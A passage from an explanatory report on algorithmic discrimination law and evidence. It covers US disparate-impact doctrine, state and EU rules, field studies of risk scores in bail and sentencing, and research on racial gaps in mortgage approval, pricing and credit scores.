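The fifth step is harder to defend. The company in *Griggs* lost although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that this finding was doubtful, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That history may explain why the justices were suspicious, but they did not make it part of the rule they announced. The Office also relies on a 2026 decision, *Louisiana v. Callais*, that limited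 claims under the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Center objects that the case was about voting. "Helpful" does not fit the 1991 statute well either, since Congress said it meant to codify business necessity as the Court had understood it in *Griggs* and other cases before *Wards Cove*.

The choice of reading could decide a case about a hiring model. The 1978 guidelines require a validation study from an employer whose model has an adverse impact. For studies that compare scores with later performance, the Office counts 34 "essential" items of documentation. Under the Office's own test, a model that predicts performance only slightly better than chance would probably pass. An applicant would then have to find an equally good model from outside the company.

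The Office accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative can be evidence of discrimination. If model multiplicity means that such alternatives almost always exist, employers have good reason to look for them. But an employer that looks for one in order to narrow a racial gap risks being accused of acting because of race. The Office does not explain how an employer could avoid both risks. Its opinion also does not address age discrimination, an omission that matters for *Mobley v. Workday*, a hiring-software lawsuit that includes age claims.

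### State laws

State law still applies where the federal government has withdrawn, and some states have added rules of their own. Some of these rules forbid an unjustified disparity, while others mainly regulate how a company uses a model.

| State | Main dates | What the rules do |
|---|---|---|
| California | In force since 1 October 2025 | Apply employment-discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the systems' data for four years |
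| New Jersey | In force since December 2025 | Set out disparate-impact liability in employment, housing, lending and other fields, including for automated tools |
| Colorado | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Require notice of automated decisions, reasons for a refusal, a chance to correct data and human review |
| Connecticut (SB 5) | Notice duties due from October 2027 | Require employers to tell people about automated tools in employment decisions |

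California and New Jersey still consider whether a neutral practice harms a group without adequate justification, which federal agencies have stopped doing. In California, evidence that an employer tested its system for bias, or failed to, can count in a discrimination case. This gives employers a reason to test but doesn't define an acceptable result. The state's employment regulations also adopt the 1978 federal guidelines, so the four-fifths rule could remain in use there after the EEOC drops it.

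Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed its start date from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with the narrower duties in the table. A company can fulfil all of these duties and still use a model with a large disparity, although ordinary discrimination law continues to apply. Connecticut's SB 5 also relies mainly on disclosure, but it rules out the use of an automated tool as a defence to a discrimination claim.

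None of these laws sets a new maximum gap between groups. New York City's audit law comes closest, since it makes employers publish ratios of selection rates, but it sets no minimum ratio.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates models by their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes choosing job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness and helping police to assess the risk that someone will reoffend. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

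The developer of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks throughout its life, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. The developer must also examine the training data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Public bodies and lenders must assess how certain systems will affect people's fundamental rights before using them.

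The Act also lets developers process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias, subject to safeguards. The lack of such data hampers auditors of US lenders.

These duties are procedural, and the Act does not define how large a disparity may remain after a developer has followed them. The permissible disparity depends on the EU's older directives against indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. They allow a neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage only if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, and they do not define "necessary" by a percentage either.

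## Criminal justice: what risk scores change in practice

Judges still decide who goes to jail when a court stops using risk scores. Whether scores make those decisions fairer depends on how biased judges are without them and how judges use them. Error rates like those of COMPAS don't answer either question, because they measure errors in the scores, not in judges' decisions.

### How biased are bail judges?

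Between November 2008 and November 2013, judges in New York City released 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants before trial. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) analysed 595,186 of these cases to find out how much of the gap the judges could justify. Judges are allowed to detain defendants who would otherwise miss court or be arrested again, and the share of such defendants might differ between the two groups.

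The researchers therefore wanted to compare white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. Nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved, which is the selective labels problem again. But New York assigned judges to hearings by rotation, so it was largely a matter of chance which of the 268 judges a defendant faced. The researchers used this in three steps:

1. Imagine a judge who releases everyone. The share of that judge's Black defendants who miss court or have a new arrest would be the true risk among all Black defendants, and the same goes for white defendants.
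2. No such judge exists, but some come close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who got into trouble, and extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. This gave an average risk of 40.0 percent for Black defendants and 33.8 percent for white ones.
3. Those totals reveal how many harmless defendants each judge had in court, and therefore what share of them the judge released.

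Here is the third step with invented numbers. "Trouble" means missing court or having a new arrest.

| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would get into trouble if released (from step 2) | 400 | 340 |
| Released | 690 | 758 |
| Released and got into trouble | 174 | 164 |
| Share of harmless defendants released | 516 of 600 (86.0%) | 594 of 660 (90.0%) |
| Share of the others released | 174 of 400 (43.5%) | 164 of 340 (48.2%) |

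The overall gap in release rates is 6.8 points. The gap is 4.0 points among harmless defendants, who make up 63 percent of all defendants, and 4.7 points among the others, for a weighted average of 4.3 points. The remaining 2.5 points reflect the higher risk in the Green group.

After allowing for the time and place of each hearing, Arnold and colleagues found that the release rate was 6.8 percentage points lower for Black defendants than for white defendants. They attributed 4.2 points of this gap, or 62 percent, to disparate impact, meaning that judges released Black defendants less often than white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. They estimated that 87 percent of the judges did this.

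This applies the equal-error standard to people, since it averages the racial gaps in the judges' false positive and false negative rates. Some of any gap in error rates could arise even if every judge held everyone to a single threshold of risk. When the researchers modelled the causes, they found evidence of this kind of statistical discrimination but also of racial bias at the margin, so part of the 4.2 points should also trouble people who prefer a single threshold.

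New York's judges usually saw a release recommendation from a six-item checklist, so their decisions are not a purely human baseline either. A finding like this also has little legal force. Arnold and colleagues say it would probably be necessary evidence in a disparate-impact case but perhaps not sufficient. Private citizens cannot bring such a case against a court under Title VI. The Justice Department could, but it has dropped disparate impact from its rules.

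### What a better predictor might achieve

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, asked whether a model could have chosen better than New York's judges. They too relied on differences in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and count as jailed the ten that the model rates riskiest. They can then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80, because the two judges saw similar defendants and every outcome is known. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try a range of assumptions about what would have happened on release.

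Simulations showed that the model could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent, while also reducing racial disparities, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. According to *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, the reduction in jailing would keep some 20,000 people out of jail in a city that jails about 50,000 a year. Black and Hispanic defendants would benefit most, because they account for nearly 90 percent of jail stays.

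The model improved so much on the judges' decisions because the judges were inconsistent. They released people with a 75 percent predicted risk nearly as often as people with a 48 percent risk. They put too much weight on the current charge and too little on the defendant's record. Strict judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of risk instead of jailing the next-riskiest people. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their general habits without their lapses.

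These results come from a simulation in which the model makes the decision, whereas in practice a judge sees a score and may ignore it. The model was also far more complex than the point scales that courts use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one justice agency, Pennsylvania's parole board, that had used an advanced machine-learning model to predict crime.

What looks like a judge's mistake may also reflect a different aim. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so a judge who privately worried about violence would look bad at predicting missed hearings. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic prediction errors, and that letting an algorithm make the decisions where those errors occurred would help. The effect of replacing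 every decision was ambiguous because it depended on how much weight one gives each type of mistake.

### The Dane County trial

The best evidence on real judges comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, which ran the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court. The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a point scale that dozens of US jurisdictions use before trial. Its nine inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history, not race or sex. It rates the risk of missing court and of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violence. A local formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation.

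Between 2017 and 2019, the judge saw the PSA only in randomly selected cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests in which the judge either set cash bail or accepted the defendant's signature instead. The percentages in this table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
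|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The table shows that judges agreed with the PSA 70 percent of the time without seeing it, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give that figure for judges who received it. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by less than six points and hardly changed the share of defendants who had to post bail. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of influence. In a national survey by DeMichele and others, 79 percent of judges said that they always or often decided in line with the recommendation, but many of them might have made the same decisions anyway.

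The PSA did not significantly change how often judges set unnecessary bail or missed people who went on to get into trouble. This was true overall, for white and non-white defendants, and for men and women. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found no substantial effect on racial differences. It did find some signs that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes.

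These interim results cover about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. Only about 150 of the defendants (8 percent) were non-white women, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect on them. The trial also measures only the change in errors. It cannot show whether the judges' error rates were equal across races to begin with, because nobody knows what the defendants who had to post bail would have done if released without bail.

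No court had let the PSA decide on its own, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results it could have had, consistent with the data. Even in the best case, following the PSA would have led to unnecessary bail orders more often than the judges' decisions did. The difference was clearest for non-white defendants, and for white defendants it was not always statistically significant. The researchers then varied the weight given to an unnecessary bail order from a hundredth of the weight of a missed offender to a hundred times as much, and the data did not favour the PSA over the judges at any weight. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judges when the researchers gave it the same facts, though that is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

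### The same score in Utah

The PSA can be more lenient than judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second randomised trial, with 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah. The judge made the first decision from a file, without a hearing and without the defendant or lawyers present. The PSA recommended release without bail for about two thirds of defendants. Judges who did not see it released 18 percent of defendants without bail, and judges who did see it released 24 percent.

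In Wisconsin the PSA recommended more bail than the judges set, and in Utah it recommended much less. Each place had its own judges and its own formula for converting the same ratings into recommendations. Whether a tool is harsher or more lenient than judges therefore depends on the court and on the threshold its officials have chosen. The Utah judges also responded to the score more than those in Dane County, perhaps because they had less other information. The paper does not report whether the extra releases went equally to white and non-white defendants.

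Imai and colleagues' main concern is with what a risk score leaves out. The PSA estimates what a person will do if released, but a judge also needs to know whether bail would change it. They sort defendants into four types:

- Safe: no new arrest, with or without bail.
- Preventable: a new arrest only if the judge does not set bail.
- Backlash: a new arrest only if the judge does set bail, for example because a few weeks in jail cost the defendant a job.
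- Hopeless: a new arrest either way.

An ordinary risk score does not show whether bail would lower a defendant's risk, leave it unchanged, or raise it. Two defendants might get the same score because each has a 40 percent risk of a new arrest if released, even though bail would reduce the first one's risk to 10 percent and leave the second one's at 40. The usual fairness measures do not capture this difference either. A score could have equal error rates across groups and perfect calibration even if the bail it triggered prevented crime in one group and caused it in the other.

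A "triage score" would estimate how likely a defendant is to be each type. Imai and colleagues have set out the mathematics but have not built one. No one can observe what the same person would do both with and without bail, so the method assumes that the data contain everything the judges knew. This assumption is more believable in Utah than in most places because the researchers had the judges' files, including the police officers' written accounts. Using this method, they found that whether judges did better with the PSA depended on how bad each outcome was assumed to be. The worse they assumed bail to be, the more the results favoured showing judges the PSA.

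### Virginia: when judges depart from the score

Virginia has used a risk score in sentencing since 2003 to pick out low-risk offenders who could get probation or another alternative to prison. Two studies found that race predicted what judges did with the recommendation.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's 2024 study, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that age, marital status, employment and race helped to predict when judges departed from the score's advice. The other traits went with more lenient sentences, but Black offenders got longer ones. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study by Yi-Jen Ho of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. The score's recommendation made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid jail, by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. It also narrowed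 the gap in how judges treated men and women. But when the score favoured an alternative to jail, judges were 6 percent less likely to give one to Black offenders than to similar white offenders, and the Black offenders served about a month longer.

When judges override a risk score, they can create a disparity that is not in the score. Suppose judges used to give probation to 150 of every 1,000 offenders in each group. A new score recommends it for 400 of every 1,000 in each group, and the judges accept the advice for 200 of the Green offenders and 240 of the Blue. Both groups now get probation more often, but the Blue rate is four percentage points higher. Neither the old decisions nor the recommendations had this gap, so an auditor who examined only the score would find perfect demographic parity.

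It is less certain that this happened in Virginia. Judges may have favoured white offenders before they had a score, and Tulane's own headline was that racial bias "persisted". Judges may also know facts that the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness, but that would explain the pattern only if such facts came up more often in Black offenders' cases.

The findings on public safety conflict. Ho found that 14 percent of offenders reoffended when the judge accepted the recommended alternative, compared with 25.7 percent when the judge chose jail instead, and concluded that following the advice reduces both jailing and crime. But the judges may have jailed the people who worried them most, in which case the difference partly reflects their skill at judging risk. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would happen if judges always followed the advice, and found less imprisonment but slightly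 more reoffending. They had to assume that the people judges jailed would have behaved like released people with the same score, so their estimate is tentative too.

Judges may also undo even-handed scores by citing them selectively. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large US courts and found that they did this to justify punitive decisions. If a judge cites high scores but ignores low ones, even an accurate tool can shift decisions only toward harsher treatment.

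### A few judges beat the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether courts should forbid judges from overriding risk scores. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges often overruled a pretrial score. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges would not count as worse predictors simply because they preferred to release more people.

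When judges overruled the algorithm, their decisions raised the share of released defendants who got into trouble by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by tossing a coin. The other tenth beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic facts such as race, while the better ones looked at mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. Weaker judges also tended to jail low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

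The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful tenth is about six people. Their results are enough to show that a ban on overrides would prevent some successful ones, but a court would have trouble identifying these judges in advance. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience. The main difference was that they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The two studies tested different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the Dane County finding that judges did better than the PSA. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and tested whether judges or the algorithm ranked defendants better. The Dane County comparison used the PSA's recommendations as they stood, including a formula that recommended bail in over a third of cases. A tool can rank people well and still give bad recommendations if its threshold for recommending bail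 is too low.

### Two decades in the federal courts

The most encouraging figures on race come from the US federal courts, which use their own Pretrial Risk Assessment. *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations* covers more than 650,000 cases from 2004 to 2024. Over that period, the racial disparity in detention recommendations fell by 75 percent. It fell significantly after 2011, when the courts reached a benchmark for full use of the tool, and the decrease lasted.

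A 75 percent fall over 20 years is not by itself evidence for the tool. A gap of eight points would also have fallen to two if it had shrunk by 0.3 points every year for other reasons, such as new training or a changing mix of charges. The sudden drop in 2011 is better evidence, because a slow trend would not produce one. But every federal district belongs to the same system, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out some other change at about the same time. The study can show that the tool did not stop the disparity from falling, although many critics expected the tool to increase it. However, the study measures recommendations, and judges may accept recommendations for one group more readily than for another, as in Virginia.

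### Which standards do the scores meet?

New York's judges fail the equal-error standard, and none of the field studies shows a risk score correcting this. In Dane County, the PSA did not change judges' errors for either racial group or any gap between the groups. COMPAS also fails the standard on its own.

Risk scores have a better record on calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group, but the evidence is limited. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies in which pretrial tools generally predicted about as well for each racial group, though three of the studies found worse predictions for defendants of colour. Few validation studies report calibration, so a court that defends its score on this ground often has no published evidence for it.

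Risk scores meet the weak standard of not making judges' decisions worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and the Dane County trial found that judges who were given scores did no worse for either race than judges working alone. These findings give little support to adopting scores to reduce bias. If the PSA alone had decided bail in Dane County, it would have done worse than the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues' model met the much stronger standard of outperforming judges, but only in simulation.

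The objection to jailing anyone on a prediction is weaker against Virginia's score, which recommends alternatives to prison, and against the PSA in Utah, where it led judges to demand bail less often. A court that wanted to use scores only to make decisions more lenient could show judges the score only when it favours release, but they would soon learn that a missing score meant an unfavourable one.

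## Lending: credit scores, mortgage approval and pricing

A lender decides whether to lend to an applicant and at what price. A model can treat groups alike in one decision but not in the other. If a bank approves Green and Blue applicants at the same rate but charges Green borrowers half a percentage point more interest than equally reliable Blue borrowers, an auditor who looks only at approvals will miss the difference in pricing.

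The best evidence concerns US mortgages, the main exception to the rule against asking borrowers about race. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires mortgage lenders to report applicants' race, sex and income. Nearly all of this research uses credit scores, which run up to about 850. A higher credit score means lower risk, whereas a higher score in the earlier examples meant higher risk.

### Mortgage denials, with and without credit scores

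*How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes The Markup's analysis of 2.4 million applications from 2019 for conventional home-purchase mortgages, which the government does not insure. The regression included 17 variables, among them race, income, loan amount and debt. Lenders were 1.8 times as likely to refuse Black applicants as similar white applicants. The figure was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants.

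These figures are odds ratios, which slightly overstate the ratio of refusal rates. If lenders refused 8 percent of white applicants, odds 1.8 times as high would mean they refused 13.5 percent of similar Black applicants, which is 1.7 times the rate for white applicants.

The Markup's analysis did not include credit scores, because the government withholds them to protect applicants' privacy. Trade associations objected that scores and credit histories could explain the gap. Martinez notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which does have the scores, still found higher denial rates for people of colour after accounting for them. That finding does not show how much of the gap the scores explain.

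*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) is a study by three Federal Reserve economists who had access to confidential records of home-purchase and refinancing applications from 2018 and 2019. They also had the recommendations of three automated underwriting systems. Two belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders, and the third to the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to people with small deposits or low credit scores. These systems estimate the risk of default without using race or neighbourhood, and the lender can overrule them.

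The table shows how many percentage points more often lenders refused each group than white applicants.

| What the comparison holds equal | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| County, month, income, loan amount and co-applicant | 8.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Also credit score | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Also debt relative to income, and loan relative to property value | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
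| Also the lender | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Also the automated recommendation | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The last row covers only the nearly nine million applications that went through one of the three systems. Adding credit scores narrows the gap between Black and white applicants by 3.4 points, more than any other step, although each variable's effect depends on the order in which the researchers add the variables.

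The Markup's figure therefore probably overstates how differently lenders treat applicants with the same finances. The two analyses cover different loans, so their results are not directly comparable. For home-purchase loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy, the closest category to The Markup's, the remaining gap was 1.5 percentage points. Lenders refused only 5.1 percent of all such applications, so this gap is substantial in relative terms, though it sounds far smaller than "1.8 times as likely". Researchers using similarly detailed records found a much larger gap, about 8 points, in Boston in the early 1990s.

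### What explains the last two points

Some of the remaining gap may reflect facts missing from the records, such as an applicant's savings. The automated systems aren't given applicants' race, yet they recommended against Black applicants 1.5 percentage points more often than against white applicants who looked identical in the data. The unexplained gaps for Black applicants were largest at lenders that were strict with white applicants and close to zero at the most lenient lenders. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that even 2 percentage points overstates the role of disparate treatment.

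This explanation fits Hispanic and Asian applicants less well. The automated systems treated them almost exactly like similar white applicants, but lenders still refused them more often. Lenders often gave an incomplete application or unverified information as the reason.

Those reasons may themselves reflect unequal treatment. In a survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of delays. If staff give some applicants less help with the forms, the underwriter will receive worse files from those applicants, and a comparison of files will miss the cause.

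Stricter rules can have a disparate impact even when a lender applies them to every applicant. Borrowers from the stricter lenders fell behind on payments less often, which gives those lenders a business reason for their rules. But the government bears most of the credit risk on many of these loans, so Bhutta and colleagues doubt that the extra strictness is entirely justified.

### Are credit scores neutral?

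Comparing people with the same credit score reveals little about bias in the score itself. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. In 2020 the average VantageScore 4.0 credit score was 719 for white people and 621 for Black people.

Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black people, 47 percent of white people and 39 percent of Asian people fell seriously behind on a payment within four years. The score therefore fails the equal-meaning standard, but the error favours Black borrowers because the score understates their risk relative to that of white borrowers.

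The opposite test compares the scores of people with the same later repayment record. Racial gaps remained in this comparison, so reliable Black borrowers could still complain that they started with lower scores than reliable white borrowers. COMPAS showed the same pattern.

VantageScore's own study in 2022 found no racial bias in its score, but it lacked data on race and used postcodes as a stand-in. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and found that the use of postcodes was the main reason the study missed a miscalibration, which favoured Black borrowers.

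The outcome a credit model is trained to predict should also be examined. By age 30, 73 percent of Black people and 36 percent of white people had a recent payment that was at least 90 days late. Most often these were phone, television and utility bills that had gone to debt collectors, followed by medical bills. Far fewer were payments on mortgages, cards or car loans. A model that predicts any missed payment may therefore be a poor guide to who will repay a mortgage, just as predicted spending was a poor guide to illness.

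Credit scores reflect more than current income. Differences in income and wealth explained at most 10 to 35 percent of the gaps in repayment. Bakker and colleagues compared children who moved at different ages and estimated that growing up in a place accounts for more than half of the differences in repayment between hometowns. An accurate credit score can therefore pass on a disadvantage that began in childhood, even if no lender has treated the borrower unfairly.

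### Thin files and noisy scores

A score can also be less informative about one group without being too high or too low on average. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) studied this problem with anonymised credit records for 50 million people. It inferred race from names and addresses and used an older version of VantageScore.

One study of credit scores could not observe whether rejected mortgage applicants would have repaid a mortgage, so it checked whether they kept up payments on credit cards, car loans and home-equity credit. By a standard measure of how well scores rank risky borrowers above safe ones, the scores were 7 percent less accurate for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent less accurate for people in the lowest quarter of incomes than for everyone else.

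One cause is the "thin" file, a credit record with few accounts or few years of history. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* notes that one late payment from years ago can do outsized damage to such a file.

Noise alone can lead a bank to refuse good borrowers. In an invented example, 100 Green and 100 Blue applicants are equally risky as groups. In each group, 80 applicants have a 5 percent risk of default and 20 have a 45 percent risk. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 10 percent.

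- All the Blue applicants have thick files, so the bank can tell them apart and lends to the 80 safe ones.
- Only 40 Green applicants have thick files, and the bank lends to the 32 safe ones among them.
- The other 60 Green applicants have files that reveal nothing. The model gives them all the group's average risk of 13 percent, and the bank refuses them, including 48 safe borrowers.

The risk estimates are calibrated in both groups, but the bank approves 80 Blue applicants and only 32 Green ones. If it accepted risks up to 15 percent, the noise would instead lead it to approve 92 Green applicants, including 12 risky ones. Noisy scores therefore hurt reliable people mainly when the average risk among applicants with thin files exceeds the bank's limit.

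Blattner and Nelson tested whether fairer training could close the gap in accuracy between minority and other applicants. They built their own models from 219 variables in the credit records of 364,979 mortgage applicants, of whom 22.9 percent belonged to minorities. They trained a separate model for each group and, in another test, gave the groups equal weight in training. Neither change narrowed the gap much, even with advanced machine learning. No training method could close it because the credit files lacked the necessary information.

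Differences in credit files, such as their length and variety, explained about half of the accuracy gap. Most of the remaining gap was among people with no past defaults. This could mean that lenders report some groups' missed payments less completely, or that some groups' defaults are harder to predict because their finances are less stable.

Blattner and Nelson estimated that if scores were equally precise for everyone, gaps in mortgage approval would shrink by up to half, and nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would correct refusals that made no economic sense. This estimate depends on a model of how lenders respond to information, but it suggests a practical remedy, which is collecting better data, such as records of rent payments. Without better data, the problem can continue, because people who cannot borrow have no chance to build a longer credit record.

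### Replacing a regression with a more complex model

Complex models may find patterns that a traditional scorecard misses, but the benefits may not reach every group. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used records of about nine million US mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013 to predict default with both logistic regression and machine learning, then compared the two estimates for each borrower.

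The machine-learning model predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the change. This can happen even if the model doesn't use race, as in this invented example of 300 borrowers. The "simple" model has to raise its estimated default rate by the same amount at each step up in debt, while the "flexible" one can match the actual rates.

| Debt | Green borrowers | Blue borrowers | Simple model's estimate | Flexible model's estimate |
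|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 85 | 1% | 2% |
| Medium | 10 | 90 | 6% | 4% |
| High | 35 | 65 | 11% | 12% |

Only borrowers with medium debt gain from the flexible model. They make up 17 percent of Green borrowers and 38 percent of Blue ones. The average Green estimate rises by half a percentage point, while the average Blue estimate falls slightly. Both models give the same estimate to Green and Blue borrowers with the same debt, and the flexible model's estimates are all correct.

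A complex model could also use proxies for race, which Fuster and colleagues call "triangulation", but they attributed most of the changes to the model's flexibility. Removing proxies would therefore have done little to prevent those changes.

To estimate the effect on lending, Fuster and colleagues added a model of a competitive market in which lenders set interest rates according to risk. They found that approvals would probably rise in every group, but average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. Whether a regulator welcomed the new prediction model could therefore depend on whether it looked at approvals or prices. The result comes from a simulation based on older loans, so it is evidence of what better prediction can do, but not of what any particular lender's model has done.

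### Do online lenders charge more fairly?

A gap in interest rates is hard to interpret because a higher rate may reflect a higher risk. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by using mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The two companies take on the risk of default and charge the lender a fee based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. If two borrowers fall in the same band for both, the lender cannot use default risk to justify charging one of them more.

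In a 2019 version of the study, Bartlett and colleagues found that Latino and Black borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more for home-purchase mortgages and 3.6 more for refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 7.9 basis points add about $200 to the first year's interest on a $250,000 loan. The extra cost totaled $765 million a year across the market. The estimate in the published version is over $450 million a year, for a set of loans that also includes FHA mortgages.

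The 2019 version became well known for finding that online lenders' price gap was about 40 percent smaller than that of face-to-face lenders. But in the published version, online lenders' gaps were similar to other lenders' on mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed. They were smaller only on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

Pricing loans with an algorithm can remove a loan officer's prejudice and still leave some groups paying more. Lenders profit by charging more to borrowers who are unlikely to compare offers. If those borrowers are disproportionately Black or Latino, a model that learns to identify them will produce a racial gap in prices. Bartlett and colleagues note that such pricing is not illegal in itself, but argue that the law prohibits it when it results in discrimination.

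Other estimates of the price gap are much smaller. Using detailed controls, Bhutta and colleagues found that Black borrowers paid interest rates 1 basis point higher than white borrowers in 2018 and 2019, and Hispanic borrowers paid rates 2 basis points higher. That is about $25 and $50 in the first year on the same $250,000 loan. Black borrowers also paid about $50 more in upfront fees, and Hispanic borrowers about $100 more. Comparing rates alone can mislead, because borrowers can pay a larger upfront fee in exchange for a lower rate.

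The evidence on mortgage approvals conflicts. The 2019 version of Bartlett and colleagues' paper found that online lenders did not discriminate in approving loans. But Bhutta and colleagues, who could control for credit scores, found an unexplained gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants of 3.9 percentage points at online lenders and 2.0 at other lenders. They do not take this as proof that algorithms discriminate, since unrecorded differences between applicants may explain it. The larger gap at online lenders does count against the idea that loan officers' prejudice causes most of the unexplained gap.

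### The Apple Card accusation

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Customer-service staff could not explain the limits, and many people concluded that the algorithm was sexist.

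New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state for the Apple Card. In March 2021 it reported no evidence of unlawful discrimination by Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally received similar results. Spouses who share their money can still have different credit histories, for example because one holds a credit card and the other is only an authorised user.

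The regulator did criticise poor customer service and a lack of transparency. The bank had hidden its reasons from customers, who took the secrecy as a sign of bias. The regulator could test that suspicion because it had access to the records. But its finding has the same limit as the mortgage studies, because comparing men and women with similar credit histories cannot show whether those histories are a fair measure of reliability.

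### Education as an input: Upstart and Earnest

Some lenders try to help people with little credit history by also considering their education. Upstart, an online company that scores applicants for banks, uses education and employment as well as credit history. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested Upstart with hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid nearly $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University.

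The test covered only three universities, so it could not measure the model's overall effect. Upstart then agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its lending model. The monitor found a significant gap in approvals between Black and white applicants and searched for a less discriminatory alternative. Its final report, in March 2024, recorded an impasse over how much loss of accuracy is acceptable in such an alternative.

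The monitor favoured treating two models as comparable if the difference in their accuracy fell within the range of statistical uncertainty. For example, if the current model ranks 75.0 percent of pairs of borrowers correctly, give or take half a point, an alternative that ranks 74.7 percent correctly would count as comparable. Upstart objected that even a small loss of accuracy could harm its business.

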